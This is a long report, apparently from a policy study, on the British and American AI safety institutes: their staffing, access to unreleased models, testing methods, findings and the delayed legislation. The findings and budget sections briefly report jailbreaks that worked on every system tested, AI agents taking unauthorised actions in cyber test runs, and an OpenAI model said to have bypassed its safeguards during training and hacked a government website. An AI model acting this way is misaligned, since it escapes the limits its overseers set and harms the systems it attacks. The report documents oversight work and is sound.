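Nationality has been a smaller obstacle. The AI Security Institute now tells applicants that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Not every job needs security vetting, but the middle levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher who has just arrived from abroad may have to wait before working on secret material.

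### Outside evaluators, public computers and an office in San Francisco

The taskforce also used outside experts. Its first partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and operate without human help. The security company Trail of Bits worked on the use of frontier AI in cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, led that work. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence new technology, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects.

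By October the 11 partners included Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Faculty, which had earlier worked on bias in software for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The partners let a team of around ten people start on several subjects at once, before it could recruit specialists in each. But the government could lose part of its new expertise when a contract or secondment ended.

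Hogarth wanted government researchers to have the same resources for safety work as researchers at the leading companies. At first, the data science team at 10 Downing Street helped them get compute. In its October report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said it had helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips, though the machine had not yet been built. The institute was promised priority access to it and to the rest of the AI Research Resource. The next government cut back that network but kept Isambard-AI.

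In May 2024, the AI Security Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with American officials and partly to recruit people who didn't want to move to London. Many frontier researchers lived in the area, and the leading American developers had offices there.

### An advisory board of scientists and security officials

The taskforce named seven members of its advisory board in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had led OpenAI's work on getting language models to do what people intend. Three members worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical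 Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, who was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit.

The two main groups needed each other's knowledge. AI researchers could find out what a model could do, while security officials knew what a hacker or a terrorist lacked. Some of what the officials knew was secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as the reason only governments could run tests on matters of national security. Hogarth told the Lords committee that he thought Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before.

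The board's role was to advise. The department's top official remained responsible for the money, ministers made policy, and the companies decided when to release their models. Having the head of GCHQ on the board probably helped the team get cooperation from the intelligence agencies, but it gave the board no authority over the companies.

The board's membership drew criticism at once. At the Lords hearing, Hogarth cited the Warnock report, which shaped British law on fertility treatment and embryo research in the 1980s, as an example of what a well-informed state can do. Baroness Harding replied that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, and that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She also thought he was building a team from a single discipline. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) noted that the Trades Union Congress had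 launched its own AI taskforce, to seek new legal protection for workers, in the same week that the government announced the board.

Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks. He said that Stokes-Lampard could speak for doctors whose patients had used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves before arriving. He said the emphasis on security was a matter of "sequencing" and argued that people outside government would also suffer if the state got security wrong. He gave the example of WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and, by his account, caused £90 million of damage.

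His answer justifies starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it doesn't really address the lack of an ethicist. A doctor can describe what AI does to patients without being an expert in weighing one group's interests against another's. The institute later broadened its staff. Chowdhury's appointment lasted only a few months, but Summerfield took over the work on social effects, and the institute's founding document listed bias, privacy and manipulation among the subjects to test. It is less clear whether the board changed. Hogarth had said more members would join, but the three he named in his May 2024 report had all been on the original list.

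### Ties to the companies and to effective altruism

The recruits' connections also drew criticism. On 30 October 2023, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. It examined the recruits' links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) argued that these two influences explained why the Bletchley summit would discuss distant catastrophes instead of harms that AI was already causing, because large companies gain when attention moves away from their present conduct.

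The links were real, but some mattered more than others. Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016, which is not unusual for a large computer science centre. Clifford's company had taken investment from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose models the taskforce expected to test. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, and the department did not reply when the journalists asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. He had also co-founded the organisation to which ARC Evals belonged, so the taskforce was working with a group connected to one of its advisers. This last link seems the most serious, because it was a specific relationship that the department could have managed in public.

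Byline Times did not identify a decision that any of these connections had changed. The taskforce had said that its appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving, but the department didn't explain to the journalists what this meant in practice. A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced policy.

A better defence is that there was hardly anyone else to hire. As Hogarth told the peers, many of the best academics had moved to private companies over the previous decade for the money and compute. Much of the research on catastrophic risk outside the companies depended on donors from the effective altruist movement. If the government had excluded everyone with ties to the companies or to these donors, it would have struggled to find anyone who could judge a developer's claims. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold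 Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the institute as a place where researchers could study these risks away from industry's conflicts of interest. This is fair for staff who had left a company and sold their shares, but less so for partner organisations that also worked for developers.

The shortage of candidates doesn't resolve the complaint about narrowness, because people who know each other and have read the same arguments may overlook the same things, even if none of them has anything to gain. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a broader criticism in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It argues that fears about human extinction often overshadowed material harms in the policy debates of 2023 and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. The British case supports this only in part. The taskforce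 did put catastrophic misuse first, but existing regulators kept their powers, and it is hard to know whether they would have done more without it.

### What the institute kept and what it gave up

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, its researchers formed the core of the new body, and Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The department also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

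The department kept two parts of the taskforce's original job: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. As late as September, Hogarth told the Lords committee that his recruits would help apply AI to public services once they had a grip on the risks. He also said that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing, and the November split followed that advice.

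Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the government's AI Council, told the same hearing that a separate central group of experts picks up deep technical knowledge faster but struggles to spread it to the rest of the organisation. The alternative is to place experts close to the people who do the everyday work, as he had seen Amazon do with its supply chain. Lawrence supported the taskforce, but he wondered why a team so concerned with security wasn't in the Ministry of Defence. He had led a group that suggested other projects to the department, including work with government call centre staff.

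The British government got the advantage he described: within a year it had a strong team of specialists. The disadvantage probably fell on civil servants buying chatbots or introducing AI in hospitals, who now had less claim on the time of the government's best AI researchers. Ministers later came back to the problem. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* shows that by July 2026 they had announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, to transform public services and promote growth. They presented this as the first time that AI would be at the very centre of government, and again took the Vaccine Taskforce as a model.

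## The United Kingdom: testing models and acting on the results

By the start of 2024 the British institute had researchers but still needed unreleased models for them to test. The companies had made no firm promise at Bletchley to supply any, which led to a public dispute within six months.

### The access dispute of April 2024

Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had let the institute test its models before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model open to the public, without giving the institute access first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that the institute had not seen.

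Not every company on Politico's list had made the same promise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the British institute pre-release access to their latest models. Meta was not among them. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta mainly dealt with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

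The AI Security Institute's account does little to contradict Politico. In May 2024 it wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it mentioned completing a pre-release test of only one frontier model. One commentator claimed online that people at the institute and at a developer had privately told them the story was badly wrong and that DeepMind was not alone. Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right, because the institute and the companies treated information about unreleased models as secret.

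### Where access stands in 2026

Access improved later in 2024. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and the institute published the results. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung from November 2024, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. Kanishka Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the total at over 30 by October 2025. The institute also tests models that are already on sale, so these totals don't show how often it got access before release.

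Ministers have been reluctant to say which companies give the institute early access to their models. In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done so, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. In another answer called *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. Ministers were more open when the news was good. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister told the Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

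In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The company had released the model to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, which doesn't fit Politico's account of Claude 3.

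The problem soon seemed to involve more than one company. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both developers to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Access had resumed at least partly by 12 October. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (WAM, 2026) reported that Narayan, by then the AI minister, had confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the institute had needed the US government's agreement.

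In 2024 the companies had complained about practical difficulty and duplication. By 2026 the institute also depended on the attitude of the American government, which in June had temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models. Britain could require testing by law before a model could be sold there, but if the American government told a company not to share a model, the company might keep it off the British market instead.

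### How a test works

A test begins with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer, who have to settle which version of the model the testers will get. Testers can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from the product customers will use if they get a version with its safeguards on. Switching some safeguards off lets them measure what the model could do for someone who had got past them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute both unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse and models with some protections switched off.

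The developer and the testers also have to agree on how long testing will last. No British law sets a minimum, and a developer with a finished product has commercial reasons to keep the period short. The British and American institutes warned in their published results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that their time and resources had been limited, and that they might have found more if they had had longer.

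The institute then examines several areas of risk, which Ilott and Leung list as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, a model's ability to act on its own, the strength of its safeguards and its effects on society. The quickest method is an automated benchmark, in which software gives the model hundreds of questions and scores the answers. Testers can repeat this for each new model with little extra work, but a high score may only mean that the model can reproduce facts that are also in textbooks.

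To examine a model more closely, the institute uses red-teaming, in which specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. The results depend partly on the specialists' skill and persistence, so someone else may find a weakness they missed.

Human uplift studies come closest to showing whether a model makes people more dangerous, which is what governments care about. Researchers recruit people similar to those who might misuse the model, such as novices or computer science students, and measure how much better they do at a potentially harmful task with AI's help. Ilott and Leung compare these studies to randomised controlled trials in medicine. The studies need volunteers and supervision, so they are probably hard to fit into a short period before a release.

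After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to change the model, strengthen a safeguard or go ahead as planned. The institute keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material. It published results from April 2024 on models that were already public, but didn't name the models. Leaving out the names may make developers more willing to cooperate, but customers can't use the results to compare products, as they could with NIST's results for each face-recognition algorithm.

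### Inspect

The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and, in April 2024, released for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring its responses. The procedure can be a single question or a long exchange in which the model uses tools, for example by running a program and reading the output. Because the parts are separate, a tester can give the same tasks to models from different companies, or keep the same model and change how much help it gets.

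Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer. For open-ended answers, Inspect lets testers have a second AI model do the marking. This saves them a lot of time, but the second model can make mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of its marks by hand.

In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations. By then, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading developers were using the software. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released an "Engineering Playbook" with more of the code behind its evaluations. New government testing teams can therefore start with working tools, and academics can rerun published tests to check the results. But developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, so the institute has a reason to withhold some questions even when they are not dangerous in themselves.

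### What the tests found

In its April 2024 tests, the institute found that even basic "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, worked on leading models. In December 2025, as the AI Security Institute, it published the much fuller *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of evaluations. The report combines results from more than 30 models to show general trends, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

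The institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. In chemistry and biology, models outperformed researchers with PhDs on some tests of scientific knowledge. They also helped people without expertise succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

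The results on safeguards were mixed. In every system they tested, the institute's staff found a "universal jailbreak", one that works across many kinds of harmful request. But while they needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, they needed more than seven hours in a model released six months later. That improvement would put off a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

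In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model did better when the testers let it use more computing power. The institute stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions and had given the model explicit instructions and access to the system.

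With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the low end would matter, because an attacker can try again unless a failed attempt gives them away. It is less certain that the model would do as well against a real company, where staff might notice the intruder and nobody would have given it access. The test is therefore good evidence that the model could link many steps together, but weaker evidence about how many real networks it could break into.

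The institute found a different kind of problem in August 2026, when it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the institute identified no resulting harm in the real world. The same rate may not apply to agents doing other work, such as booking travel. But the tests themselves can be hazardous, so a government that runs them needs people who can contain an agent as well as score it.

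### What developers and ministers did with the results

Some developers have repaired safeguards because of the institute's work. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The Economist reported in February 2026 that the institute had found several serious vulnerabilities in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the developer had fixed them before launch. When the government published the Trends Report, Narayan said that the purpose of testing was to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

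These cases are the strongest evidence that the institute's expertise had a practical effect, because they connect specific findings to the fixes that followed. OpenAI had an interest in appearing cooperative, but it also had to admit that outsiders had found weaknesses in its safeguards. The company and the government wanted the same thing in the areas that were fixed, so a finding that called for an expensive delay would be a harder test.

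The results also influenced the government's own actions. After the Mythos Preview test, two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter asking businesses to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority". The letter was only advice, but it came quickly and concerned the danger that the institute had measured. By October 2026 the government had also run two pilots using frontier AI to look for flaws in its own systems, and WAM reported that they had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities.

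### A new name, a new home and more money

In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said it reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although bias had been among its subjects when it opened.

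The institute's focus did change, but less than its new name suggests. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that the country could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. The institute also kept studying how AI affects ordinary users. The Trends Report found that nearly 10% of people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. In June 2026, the institute published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked.

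The institute moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Narayan, the minister responsible for it, attends cabinet. Hogarth had reported directly to Sunak in 2023, so the move partly restored the early arrangement.

The institute's directors can now reach the prime minister easily. On 30 November 2026 they published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. As the Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much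 more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director on 7 September that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute gave evidence to the committee in October, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had done so.

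The Budget of 28 October promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this money would cover, although it said that a smaller grant to another body, the AI Economics Institute, would last three years. DSIT, the now-abolished science department, had planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, down from £66 million in 2025–26. If the new money is spread evenly over the last three of those years, the institute's annual budget will rise to £100 million.

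The Budget came after several alarming incidents. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had discovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

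Most of the new security money went to other organisations. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Professional Security (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. The biological programme includes a new laboratory that will get up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits will make the budget go further, but they tie a public security body to two companies whose products the government tests.

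### The law that has not arrived

British governments have increased the institute's budget much more readily than its powers. In March 2023, three months before Hogarth's appointment, the government published a white paper that proposed no new legislation and left existing regulators to apply general principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, later told a parliamentary committee that the paper's tone, though not its content, had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety".

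Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they saw as a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in a July written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". By then the Guardian had reported two delays, the first because ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and the second because they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

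The promise then became vaguer. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, Narayan replied by describing the voluntary system. In August 2026, after the institute had reported the unauthorised actions by AI agents, he defended that system again but did not rule out legislation. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against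 AI threats*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributed the vagueness to the government's struggle to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Two parliamentary committees have asked for more. On 14 September one of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI Act and a single statutory body to oversee AI in every sector (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The body could test new systems before they went on the market and withdraw risky ones. Three lawyers, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), doubted in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

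The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

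A good argument for keeping the testers separate from the regulator is that developers may be more willing to show a weakness to researchers who can't fine them for it. But the events of September 2026 showed that goodwill gives little protection when a company or its government has other priorities. The committee's plan would keep the informal relationship and add a regulator that could act if that relationship broke down. The regulator would have to compete with both the institute and the companies for technical staff.

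At the end of November, Burnham still preferred agreement to compulsion. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He would also seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027, partly to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make possible victims of AI-assisted attacks, such as hospitals, power companies and data centres, defend themselves better and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The prime minister announced no new legal duties for the companies that build the models.

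## The United States in 2023 and 2024: a testing institute inside a standards agency

The American government also announced an AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, but placed it inside an existing agency, NIST. NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce (2023), said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute started with NIST's reputation but no budget of its own, whereas Britain's taskforce had started with £100 million and the prime minister's backing.

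### Why NIST got the job

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said NIST was chosen for its long history of developing standards. NIST was also not a regulator, so developers could trust it more easily, but it could not make them cooperate.

In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance that Congress had told it to write for organisations that build or use AI. An organisation that follows the framework decides who is responsible for an AI system, works out where the system could do harm, tests for those harms and acts on what it finds. NIST calls these steps govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so two companies can both follow it and make different decisions about the same risk.

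Industry's acceptance of the framework was a good reason to trust NIST to write standards, but weaker evidence that NIST could examine a frontier model. This is because the framework covers all kinds of AI, and NIST had written most of it before ChatGPT came out.

### The companies' promises and the president's order

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Biden. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws.

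The companies could choose the experts, and they didn't promise to give government testers access to anything. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, a legal summary, notes that the commitments were non-binding and applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available. GPT-4 was therefore exempt.

Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even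 if its developer had added safeguards.

Until officials worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full theoretical speed to reach the main threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that threshold, so the order, like the July commitments, was aimed at the next generation of models.

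Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to hand over the results of their safety tests, including any on biological weapons, hacking and whether a model could copy itself. This gave American officials a legal right to information that British officials could only ask for, but the order didn't let anyone in government test the models to check the developers' results.

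Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. This let him act quickly without a new law from Congress, but it also let his successor drop the duty just as quickly. It was also debatable whether a law written during the Korean War to secure military supplies should cover safety tests on software.

The Department of Commerce described its role under the order as a mixture of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures". The reports went to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, while NIST handled standards and evaluation. This put the department's legal power and its testers in different offices. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

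Biden also gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and on how developers should red-team their models. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same time to plan its own tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. A year after the order, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than one hundred in all. This was impressive administration, but many of the actions were reports, plans and guidelines, so the total is weak evidence that anyone had become safer.

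### The leaders and a disputed appointment

Raimondo named the institute's first leaders in February 2024. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the director was Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer.

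In April, Raimondo added five people, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records. The best known was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, who had been on the British taskforce's advisory board. At OpenAI he had helped develop a method, now a standard part of making chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The other four were mainly officials and academics, so Christiano was probably the only one of the seven leaders who had worked on language models at a frontier developer.

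In March, before his appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited two anonymous sources who said that NIST employees were threatening to resign. The employees feared that his ties to effective altruism, and to the view that the long-term future matters most, would damage the institute's objectivity. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, treated the revolt as a rumour.

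The worry was reasonable whether or not anyone planned to resign. NIST depends on rival companies accepting its measurements, and Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. Raimondo replied that the appointees were "the best in their fields", as FedScoop reported, but this addressed their competence rather than their possible bias. The institute's published results are a better defence, because they are cautious and several found that models did worse than human experts. Christiano also didn't have to steer the institute towards catastrophic risks, because Biden had already ordered officials to look at biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control.

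In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST with a different complaint, about its plans for research grants connected to the institute. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* says they were especially concerned about a partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism, because NIST had not announced a competitive process. NIST should be able to show how it chooses its partners, because its neutrality is its main asset.

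### A large consortium and a small budget

NIST has always relied on outsiders to help write standards. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop guidelines and tests for AI safety. By that autumn, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all joined, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to Fortune (2025).

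The consortium gave NIST access to far more knowledge than it could afford to hire. But most of these people worked for someone else, so the consortium's size is not a measure of the government's own capacity. Some worked for companies whose models the institute hoped to test. It makes sense to ask developers how to design a test, but the government still needs its own staff who can tell when a developer is suggesting an easy one.

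The institute had little money to hire such people. In March 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would get up to $10 million to set it up. This was less than a tenth of what Britain had promised its taskforce a year earlier, although part of the British money was for other purposes. That same month, the Washington Post described leaks, mould and power cuts in NIST's buildings. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* mentions that the institute had established a presence in the San Francisco area by May. This put it close to the developers and the people it wanted to recruit.

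### Getting access to unreleased models

On 29 August 2024, ten months after its launch, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements together with the British institute.

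TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements were not legally binding. They were still more specific than the Bletchley texts, because they named the two companies and covered models that didn't yet exist. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in April had called pre-deployment testing difficult to implement, welcomed the deal and added that the British institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. So Anthropic had overcome at least some of the difficulty within about two months.

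### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first published result of these agreements was a joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Four weeks later the institutes published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a technical report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024). In describing their method, the institutes say only that they had "a limited period of access", which could mean days or weeks.

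The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Before the full tests, staff ran practice tasks, reviewed the results by hand and fixed problems in their own instructions and tools that might have held the model back. In many of the full tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools until it finished the task or ran out of steps. In the hacking tests, it got ten attempts at each task, and one success counted as solving it.

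| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (average score) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. There were only 14 apprentice-level tasks, of which the new model solved five and its predecessor four. In the American hacking test, the new model was behind by one challenge out of 40. All the models failed the three British tasks meant for experienced professionals. The results suggest a modest improvement and no sudden leap in dangerous skills.

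In biology, only the American institute published its findings. It gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical lab research and compared it with experts who had PhDs. With software for analysing genetic sequences, the model did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and proteins, but it was still well behind them at planning cloning experiments and correcting lab procedures. Without the software, it did much worse on the DNA and protein questions, so testers who had not provided the software would have underestimated what a user with such tools could do with the model.

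*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the biology and safeguard results alarming and said they showed how important the institute's work was. This overstates the evidence on biology. The American testers noted that multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a person would succeed in a real laboratory, and they hadn't tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

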